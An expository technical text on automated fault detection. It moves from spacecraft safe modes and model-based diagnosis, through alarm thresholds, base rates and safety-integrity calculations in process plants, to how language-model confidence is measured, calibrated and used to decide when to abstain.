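Most spacecraft protect themselves with much simpler software than Livingstone 2, and Earth Observing One carried both kinds. Its main computer compared individual readings with fixed limits. If the battery's charge stayed below 85% for three consecutive checks, the computer sent a warning message. If the charge fell to between 30% and 70%, the computer ran a stored list of commands that switched off equipment and put the satellite into a protective state.

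The satellite's power system had its own processor, which provided a backup with looser limits. Engineers programmed it to overwrite the charge reading with 50%, whatever the true charge, if the battery voltage dropped below 25.2 volts. This false reading was certain to trip the main computer's check and trigger a safe response.

Hayden and colleagues compare this arrangement with Livingstone 2, and neither comes out ahead on every point:

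| | Limit checks on Earth Observing One | Livingstone 2 on the same satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Usually one reading per check | Commands and readings from several parts together |
| One fault with many effects | Many alarms, with no indication of the cause | A diagnosis that can identify the cause and clear the affected parts |
| Faulty sensor | No way to distinguish it from a real problem | The sensor appears among the candidates |
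| Urgency | Worse readings trigger stronger responses | No indication of how serious a fault is |
| Response | Commands that protect the satellite | A report to the ground |
| Changing the software | Operators can disable a single check | Engineers must revise and retest a shared model |

Simple checks are practical because operators can easily switch them off when they don't apply. One check stopped the satellite from turning towards the Sun with its instrument covers open, which would have damaged the instruments. The same manoeuvre is safe in the Earth's shadow, so operators switched the check off beforehand and on again afterwards. Livingstone 2 was less flexible and had to start while the satellite was idle. It could not work out an unfamiliar starting state from the sensors, so starting it at any other time would have raised false alarms.

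Safe mode is a spacecraft's last layer of protection. The spacecraft shuts down whatever it does not need, keeps itself powered, warm and able to communicate, and waits for people on Earth to find out what happened. It can do this without diagnosing the fault, because the same response suits a failed sensor, a software crash and a dozen other faults. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) used a database of 240 safe mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each. NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to Jupiter and, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025), had recovered by 10 April 2025.

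A spacecraft loses working time in safe mode, and a badly chosen limit can trigger safe mode when nothing is wrong. *In-Flight Experience and Operations of the 3U-Mission SONATE* (Schwarz, Balagurin and colleagues, 2022) describes a small German satellite that was colder than expected after its launch in 2019 and put itself into safe mode. This switched off the radio beacon that would have helped its operators find it among the many satellites released with it. Its temperature limits kept triggering safe mode until the operators changed them.

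### Why projects did not adopt model-based diagnosis

Nayak and colleagues wrote after the Deep Space 1 flight that NASA's missions had become more willing to deploy highly autonomous systems. James Kurien, a co-author, also helped develop Livingstone 2. Eleven years later, Kurien and R-Moreno's *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010) reported that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone in operations or flown it again as an experiment. They also knew of no project that had adopted another model-based diagnoser in operations. Their report is stronger evidence because they had spent years on the technology and had hoped it would be adopted.

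Their earlier paper, *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008), had already examined what went wrong. It argues that honest expectations based on what a technology can do may differ from its net effect on the customer's problems. The paper's method takes a mission that has already flown and works out how much it would have gained from perfect diagnosis and recovery, which sets an upper limit on the benefit. The paper then identifies everything that must happen for a real diagnoser to deliver any of that value, and estimates the expected benefit for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers.

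A made-up example shows how far the expected saving can fall below the upper limit. Suppose a spacecraft enters safe mode 11 times and loses four days each time. A perfect diagnoser could save at most 44 days. If the model covers only half the faults, the diagnosis is right 90% of the time, and a safe repair is available on board in 40% of cases, the expected saving is 44 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about eight days. The project must weigh that saving against the cost of building and testing the model, and the risk that the diagnoser will trigger a harmful repair on a healthy spacecraft. Testing alone is a serious burden. The Remote Agent team, for example, could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of Deep Space 1's most realistic test systems.

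The developers favor Livingstone 2 partly because its reasoning software stays the same from one spacecraft to the next, so engineers need to write only a new model and the software that feeds it. Hayden and colleagues also argue that separate limit checks become hard to manage as a system grows, because engineers must work out by hand how the checks affect one another. They concede that nobody had yet tried Livingstone 2 on a very large system. Reuse was incomplete on Earth Observing One, where the team had to write a new interface to handle delays and lacked the resources to extend the model as far as they wanted.

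Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio argue instead that traditional protection is designed to stop safely, when a mission may need to carry on. On-board planning software cannot choose a sensible next step without accurate, timely information about what still works. This argument is strongest when a spacecraft cannot wait for instructions, for example during a landing. Designers have made sure that most missions so far could wait, so the saving that Kurien and R-Moreno looked for was small from the start. It could be larger if future missions leave more decisions to on-board software.

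Lack of experience also perpetuates itself. Chung and colleagues point out that without proper testing, people will have little confidence in decisions based on an automated diagnosis, and operators will often have to review them. These reviews take up much of the time the diagnoser was supposed to save, so projects have less reason to fly one, and engineers don't get the flight record that would build confidence.

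### Whether the 2010 verdict still holds

Small experiments have continued. SONATE carried a model-based diagnoser called ADIA-L from 2019 to 2020. Schwarz and colleagues report positive results but give no figures for correct diagnoses or false alarms. They had to cut the experiments short because of a poor radio link and the pandemic. Researchers at MIT and JPL are still working on the problem. For example, Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues' *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System* uses a simplified power system.

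More of the recent effort has gone into detectors that learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag departures from it. Machine learning is well established in orbit. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) lists missions that have used it for tasks such as cloud detection, and some have trained models on board. Its adoption for fault detection has been slower. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024), a study from Airbus and Delft, describes fixed thresholds on single signals as the traditional onboard method and calls the learned alternative experimental until engineers have thoroughly proved its robustness.

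Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze (2026) reduced one detector's memory use to 59 kilobytes, small enough for a miniature satellite, but tested it on recorded data rather than in flight. Trust remains a problem. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) calls it unacceptable for a detector to give little insight into why it raised an alarm, and tests a more transparent design on synthetic faults.

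Ground teams have gone further. EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite organisation, uses learned detectors on selected readings in routine reports for some of its missions. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025) find that such tools detect odd behaviour much faster than people, but also flag a lot of new, harmless behaviour, because an ageing satellite's readings keep drifting away from the detector's training data. When the cooling of one instrument on the Sentinel-3 satellites stops, the detectors flag unusual temperatures across the spacecraft and even changes in reaction wheel speed. Every detection is correct, but together they can obscure the cause, much as a power failure on Earth Observing One would have set off many limit checks at once.

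None of this work describes a mission that routinely relies on model-based diagnosis, so the 2010 verdict still appears to hold. The verdict is less certain for commercial satellites, because their operators don't have to publish how they handle faults. The survey *Space AI* (2025) describes a cautious routine for spacecraft that recover by themselves: isolate the suspect part, switch to a configuration known to be safe, and keep essential functions running until people on the ground can check.

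## How to set alarm thresholds and work out what they miss

Most faults in a chemical plant or a waterworks affect continuous quantities, such as flows, levels and temperatures. Coarse categories like Livingstone's can hide a slow change in such a quantity, so a diagnoser for a plant has to compare numerical values. Someone then has to set the threshold at which a difference raises an alarm.

### Predicting a reading and checking it

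Consider a tank that a pump fills and an outlet pipe drains. Its floor area is 1 square metre, so 10 litres of water raise the level by 1 centimetre. At its present speed, the pump should deliver 100 litres a minute. When the water is L metres deep, the outlet releases 50√L litres a minute, which at 4 metres is also 100, so the level should stay at 4 metres. (This form of equation comes from Bartyś (2021), in *Fault compensation effect in fault detection and isolation*; the round numbers are for convenience.)

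An observer is a program that runs a copy of this model alongside the real tank. Every minute it uses the command sent to the pump and its own estimate of the level to predict what the level gauge should read a minute later. The residual is the actual reading minus this prediction. The observer then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading (halfway, in this example), so that an error in its starting estimate soon dies away.

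Suppose the tank cracks and loses 20 litres a minute. After one minute the observer predicts 4.00 metres but the gauge reads 3.98, so the residual is −2 centimetres. The observer corrects its estimate to 3.99. A minute later the gauge reads 3.96, and the residual is −3. It then goes to −3.5 and −3.75, and settles near −4 for as long as the leak lasts. A leak of 5 litres a minute would settle near −1. If instead the gauge slips and reads 4 centimetres low, the residual jumps to −4 and then halves every minute, because each correction moves the observer's estimate halfway to the false reading.

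*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) shows how to build an observer whose output equals the size of the fault and is unaffected by ordinary disturbances. Such an observer exists for fewer systems than one that only detects the fault, and the designer has to know the fault's shape in advance, such as a sudden jump or a steady drift.

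### What a pattern of residuals indicates

The level residual shows that water is missing but not where it went. If the plant also has flow meters at the tank's inlet and outlet, an engineer can calculate three residuals in litres a minute:

- **Inflow:** the inlet meter's reading minus what the pump should deliver at its commanded speed.
- **Balance:** the inlet meter's reading, minus the outlet meter's reading, minus the water that the tank is gaining.
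- **Outflow:** the outlet meter's reading minus 50√L at the measured level.

Different faults then leave different patterns, which engineers call signatures:

| Fault | Where | Inflow | Balance | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump delivers 80 | Actuator | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed pipe loses 20 before the inlet meter | Process | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tank leaks 20 | Process | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Outlet is partly blocked and passes 80 | Process | 0 | 0 | −20 |
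| Inlet meter reads 20 too low | Sensor | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Outlet meter reads 20 too low | Sensor | 0 | +20 | −20 |

In one design, each equipment fault disturbs only one residual, while a faulty meter disturbs every residual that uses its reading. Another design uses a set of observers, each insensitive to one particular fault. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) explains that when a fault occurs, every residual passes its threshold except the one from the observer insensitive to that fault.

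Many diagnosers record only whether each residual is zero. The faulty inlet meter then looks the same as a worn pump combined with a leaking tank, since either would disturb the inflow and balance residuals. The sign rules out the second explanation, because a leak makes the balance residual positive and here it is negative. Kościelny and Bartyś (2025), in *Investigating the Problem of Misdiagnosis in Model-Based Fault Diagnosis*, found that diagnosers that ignore the sign list physically impossible states among their candidate diagnoses, even with a perfect model and no noise. They include Reiter's method in this criticism and recommend keeping the sign.

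Two faults can also cancel each other's effect on a measurement. If the tank leaks 20 litres a minute while a blockage holds back the same amount, the level stays at 4 metres and the level residual stays at zero. Bartyś simulated a tank in which a blockage grew slowly and a leak began about 14 hours later. With only an inflow meter and a level gauge, the residual stayed below its threshold for the whole 56 hours. When an outflow meter was added, the diagnoser reported the blockage after 23 hours and the leak about 18 hours after it began. A lower threshold would have shortened both delays.

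### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold also raises more false alarms. Suppose that noise makes the level residual of the healthy tank vary around zero in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, independently from minute to minute. The table shows what three thresholds would do, using the small leak of 5 litres a minute, which shifts the average residual by only 1 centimetre:

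| Alarm if the residual exceeds | False alarms | Average time to detect the small leak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 66 a day | 6 minutes |
| 3 cm | 4 a day | 44 minutes |
| 4 cm | 1 every 11 days | 12 hours |

None of these is correct in itself. Twelve hours may be acceptable for water and far too long for chlorine.

Averaging improves the trade-off for small, lasting faults. The average of 16 successive residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.25 centimetres. If the program checks this average every 16 minutes against a threshold of 0.75 centimetres, it raises one false alarm about every four days and finds the small leak in about half an hour. Both figures are better than those for the 3-centimetre threshold on single readings. Averaging also slows the response to a burst tank, so an engineer might add a high threshold on single readings for large faults.

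### How often an alarm is real

How much an operator should trust an alarm also depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and the detector raises an alarm in 99% of hours with a fault and 0.1% of hours without one. In 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, it will raise on average 0.99 real alarms and about 10 false ones (9,999 × 0.001). So about 9% of its alarms will be real (0.99 / (0.99 + 10)).

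Catching more faults would hardly change this. Even if the detector never missed a fault, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about half. A plant with 500 such detectors would have a false alarm every two hours, and operators who repeatedly find no fault may stop checking the alarms.

A 9% chance of a fault is still 900 times the chance before the alarm. It justifies sending someone to look at the tank, though perhaps not shutting down the plant. An hour without an alarm is much more conclusive, because it leaves only about a one-in-a-million chance that a fault is present.

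That reassurance depends on the 99% detection rate, which is harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms during months of healthy operation, but they need faults to measure detection. Kościelny and Bartyś note that for nuclear power stations and chemical reactors it is very difficult, and often impossible, to collect data from emergency conditions. If the detector catches only half of all faults instead of 99%, the chance of a fault in an hour without an alarm is 50 times higher, and data from healthy operation would not reveal this.

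### Faults that no computation can separate

The worn pump and the leaking feed pipe have the same pattern in the table of signatures, because in both cases 80 litres a minute reach the inlet meter and everything beyond that point behaves identically. A better algorithm or a longer record therefore cannot separate them. Another flow meter, right at the pump, would separate them because it would read 80 if the pump were worn and 100 if the pipe leaked.

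The new meter can also fail, which adds another possible fault. Bartyś points out that a plant generally has fewer measurements than possible faults, counting instrument faults, so some faults will remain undetectable or indistinguishable from one another.

Diagnosability is whether the available observations can distinguish a given fault from normal operation and from other faults. For machines that move between discrete states, the standard definition comes from a 1995 paper by Meera Sampath and colleagues. Under that definition, a fault is diagnosable if, whatever the machine does afterwards, the observations will show within some fixed number of events that the fault has occurred. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the definition to work on car exhaust systems and on heating and ventilation, where sensors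 were few and the parts often hard to reach.

*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) describes a heating system with a pressure sensor on its pump and a flow sensor at its valve. While the pump is off, the sensors show no pressure and no flow, whether the valve is open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. If the valve sticks closed during this time, the fault is undetectable until the pump starts and the controller commands the valve to open. The sensors then show pressure without flow. A system that can idle indefinitely would fail the strict definition of diagnosability, so Sampath and colleagues use a weaker one that requires detection only after an event that should expose the fault, such as the command to open.

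An engineer can test whether a fault is diagnosable before building the machine. Lafortune and colleagues describe a method that pairs two copies of a model of the machine, one with the fault and one without. A program then searches for runs of the two copies that could continue indefinitely while producing the same observations. If it finds such a pair, the fault is not diagnosable, and the engineer can use the matching runs to judge where another sensor would help.

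### Faults that a controller hides

Most tanks have a controller that adjusts the pump to keep the level constant. If the tank again leaks 20 litres a minute, the controller speeds up the pump until it delivers 120 litres a minute, and the gauge returns to 4.00 metres. An alarm on the level alone would not go off. If the pump can deliver at most 130, the level stays normal until the leak exceeds 30 litres a minute, and by then the controller cannot speed up the pump any further.

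The leak now shows in the pump command instead of the level. An observer that receives the command can still find the leak. Its model predicts that a flow of 120 will raise the level by 2 centimetres a minute, but the level does not rise, so the residual again settles near −4. In Bartyś's simulations, closing the control loop did not make the diagnosis worse as long as each residual responded to only one fault.

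A faulty gauge is more dangerous, because the controller acts on its reading. If the gauge reads 41 centimetres low, the controller raises the true level to 4.41 metres while the display shows 4.00. At that depth the outlet releases 105 litres a minute, so the pump has to deliver the same amount. A leak of 5 litres a minute would produce the same pump command and the same gauge reading. An outlet meter can distinguish the two faults, because it would show 105 litres a minute with the faulty gauge and 100 with the leak.

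Engineers often design the controller before they think about diagnosis. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) warn that designing the two separately can significantly affect diagnosability, and propose designing them together. In *Enhancing Fault Isolation Through Nonlinear Controller Design*, Ohran, Mhaskar and colleagues also design the controller and the diagnosis together, but for continuous processes. They choose the control law so that specific faults remain distinguishable while the controller is running.

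### Diagnostic coverage and proof tests

Safety equipment poses a different problem because it is idle most of the time. An emergency shut-off valve may stand open for years, and a seized valve looks the same as a working one until it has to close. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore measures the reliability of such equipment by the average probability that it will fail when needed.

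Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* explains the standard's terms. A failure is dangerous if it could prevent the equipment from doing its safety job. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures detected by automatic built-in tests, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. It excludes faults that people find during periodic inspections, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

Suppose a valve has one dangerous failure per million hours and no built-in tests, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure can occur at any time between tests, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval, or 4,380 hours. The average probability of failure on demand is 0.000001 × 4,380, or about 0.0044, which means the valve would fail to close in about one of every 230 emergencies.

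With built-in tests that have 90% coverage, only one failure per ten million hours remains hidden, which contributes 0.00044. The detected failures contribute their rate multiplied by the time the valve is out of action, which comes to only 0.000007 if a repair takes eight hours. But if operators wait a month to repair a detected fault, the total rises to 0.0011, mostly because of the detected failures.

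The standard divides these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the range for level 2 as 0.001 to 0.01 and for level 3 as 0.0001 to 0.001. The 90% coverage therefore moves the valve from level 2 to level 3, but the month's delay returns it to level 2.

By definition, the built-in tests cannot find the remaining 10%. Only an external test, which engineers call a proof test, can. For the valve, this means closing it and checking that the flow stops. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) say in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming a proof test finds every hidden failure is overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately disturbing a running process is often impractical or dangerous.

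The 61508 Association describes a typical gap in proof testing, in which technicians time a valve as it closes and inspect it but do not check whether it leaks when shut. Internal leakage accounts for 15% of the valve's failures, so the proof test finds at most 85%. If the 85% figure also applies to the valve with 90% coverage, and nobody overhauls that valve for ten years, its average probability of failure rises from 0.00044 to just over 0.001. In the Association's example of a complete shutdown system, allowing for imperfect proof tests cut the system's risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

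The 90% coverage figure usually comes from a desk analysis. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, estimate the failure rates and mark which failures the built-in tests would detect. A failure nobody listed does not lower the figure. The calculation also includes only random hardware failures, so it would leave out a programming error like the one that blocked Remote Agent.

### Detectors that learn from data

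Writing equations for a whole plant takes a lot of work, so many recent detectors learn from the plant's records instead. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes the usual method, in which engineers train a model to reproduce data from fault-free operation and the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. That error is a residual from a learned model, so the same trade-offs and base rates apply.

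Such a detector needs no examples of faults, which is useful where faults are rare, and it can flag faults that nobody foresaw. But most tests of these detectors use the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 simulation of a chemical plant. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) warns that simulated data are much better behaved than real data, and that learned methods are still largely unproven on real industrial processes.

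*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two pilot-plant processes at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those commonly reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulation. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the process and the measure of success, so a good score on the simulation is a poor guide to which detector to buy. *NoBOOM* (2025), a collection of real process data that includes records from a running BASF plant, also concludes that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement for real data.

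Changes in operating conditions can cause both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose the tank normally runs at 4 metres but runs at 2 metres for another product. The equation 50√L covers both depths, but a detector trained only on operation at 4 metres may treat healthy operation at 2 metres as a fault. If it is trained on both depths without data on which product the plant is making, it may miss a fault that drains the tank to 2 metres. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies this "blind spot" in the simulated chemical plant, with product mixes ranging from 50/50 to 90/10. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) also cautions that a detector trained in one mode of operation may not work in another.

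Naming an unfamiliar fault is harder than detecting it. A program that has learned to sort faults into 20 known types will give a new fault one of those 20 names unless it has an "unknown" option, as Livingstone's models did. *Open-set* methods add that option, and *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) applies the idea to plants with several operating modes.

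Published detection rates also need converting before an operator can use them. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) compares five learned detectors on three industrial datasets by the share of anomalies they catch at a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate amounts to about 14 minutes of false alarms a day, though it may be a fair basis for ranking detectors. If 1 hour in 10,000 contains a fault and 1% of the other hours contain a false alarm, only about 1% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every fault. The comparison also uses thresholds set on the test data, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before the faults occur.

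## How to measure whether a language model knows when it is wrong

A user can set a threshold on a language model's confidence, much as a plant operator does with a residual, then accept the answers above it and check the rest. Whether this works depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

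### Three measures, and why one is not enough

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Model C gives 90% when it is right and 20% when it is wrong.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bands of confidence, such as 90–100%. The researcher finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. All of Model A's answers are in one band, where average confidence and the share of right answers are both 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, even though it flags none of its errors.

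The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving all of them would not change it.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

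| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1 |

A scores better than B on both ECE and the Brier score. Yet a user who checks every answer from B with a confidence below 95% will find all 30 errors without checking any right ones. No threshold does this for A. B's confidences are on the wrong scale, which a user can correct by recalibrating them on questions with known answers. Recalibration can't help A, because its confidences don't indicate which answers are wrong.

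The share of warnings that are correct depends on how often the model is wrong, as well as on AUROC. When errors are rare, most warnings can be false even if AUROC is high, just as most alarms for a rare fault are false.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The confidence measure that needs the least extra computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which the software already computes. But if the model could equally well write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", the probability is split among them, so each looks doubtful even though they mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

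A second query avoids much of this problem. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True", which researchers call P(True). This probability still needs recalibration. When Moon (2026) applied a 75% threshold to the raw probability in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the result was worse than not answering any questions.

Asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage is simpler and works with any chatbot, but the figures tend to bunch near the top of the scale. For most of the small open models Moon tested, nearly all the figures were close to the maximum.

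Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, which requires a separate run for each answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two runs per question on 4,326 short factual questions. If the same model classified its two answers as inconsistent, the procedure gave no answer. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%.

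Semantic entropy extends this idea to answers with different wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Suppose ten runs produce ten different sentences about Australia's capital, six naming Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy formula that de Kleer and Williams used to choose measurements, −Σ p log p, gives 0.90 with natural logarithms. It would give 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

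This requires ten answers and up to 45 comparisons of meaning, a number that grows with the square of the number of answers, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out. The method also catches only errors that vary from run to run. If training has left "Sydney" firmly in the weights, all ten runs will name Sydney and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly claim to detect only a subset of false answers, the arbitrary ones. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that the underlying probabilities can be very sensitive to small changes in the model. (Developers can also read a model's activations with a separate probe, which is a form of outside monitoring.)

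### What training does to calibration

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied P(True) and a second measure, P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, which it can estimate before answering. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that self-evaluation improves as models get larger, but that calibration is worse on complex and unfamiliar tasks.

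A year later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that further training could undo good calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint the charts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and attribute the good calibration to the first stage of training, which penalises probabilities that do not match how often things occur in the text. If a model gives 90% to options that are right only 70% of the time, lowering those probabilities improves its training score.

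Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers doesn't push a model to be well calibrated, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that such rewards often harm calibration. When they added a Brier score to the reward, both accuracy and calibration improved.

Moon tested four families of open models at successive stages of training. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points but left accuracy almost unchanged. After Moon rescaled the confidence figures with one fitted constant per model, calibration was about as good as before preference training. AUROC also barely changed, so the training had mostly altered the scale of the confidence figures, as in model B, and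 not how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found models that discriminated well but were poorly calibrated.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 recent commercial models on 200 questions and used the Brier score to grade the confidence percentages they stated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester, while several scored worse than someone guessing at random and reporting their true odds of being right.

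A model's calibration depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and considerably underconfident on easy ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The models' ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and all ten had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time.

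### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they end up selecting models that guess.

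On a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the tester sets L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle penalty as 2.) At a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely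 to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

Many tests for people already penalise errors. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the main tests, because separate tests of false answers attract little attention. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that instructions can affect whether a model answers. When the question included an instruction to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

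Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold, and that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves no room for a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about tests but also blames training that rewards confident, fluent answers whether or not they are accurate. New leaderboards would not directly change those rewards.

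### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

The remedy assumes that a model can compare its chance of being right with the threshold. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The two-run consistency check improved their scores under every stated penalty. The new grading would therefore reward such a check, but the test doesn't show that this grading would lead developers to build models that guess less.

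Other tests found that models barely responded to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence, and found that they often answered when it was below the threshold for answering. Using an external rule to withhold those answers reduced the losses of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, but they all still scored below zero, the score for never answering.

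*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), reports that models overestimated their chances of success. When they chose whether to attempt tasks on which failure was costly, their choices were roughly rational given those estimates. A user can correct a model that ignores sound estimates by applying an outside threshold, but inflated estimates need to be recalibrated first.

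Moon separated the effect of the confidence threshold from the effect of offering the option to abstain. In 12 versions of small open models given a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point. There was little room for it to rise above 91%, but it also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions. Someone who saw only the 91% could mistake it for evidence that the models were weighing their chances of being right.

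Training has more effect than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 for errors. It learned to decline about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. A model trained this way suits only one level of risk. When they trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the question stated, it responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first success at training a model to adjust, using a schedule that varies the threshold. Moon's own attempt with a different method had failed, because the trained model answered only 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5.

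### Forecasting success on a long task

A user may want to know whether a model will succeed before giving it an hour of work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts for 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. This second copy could read files but not run tests.

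| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
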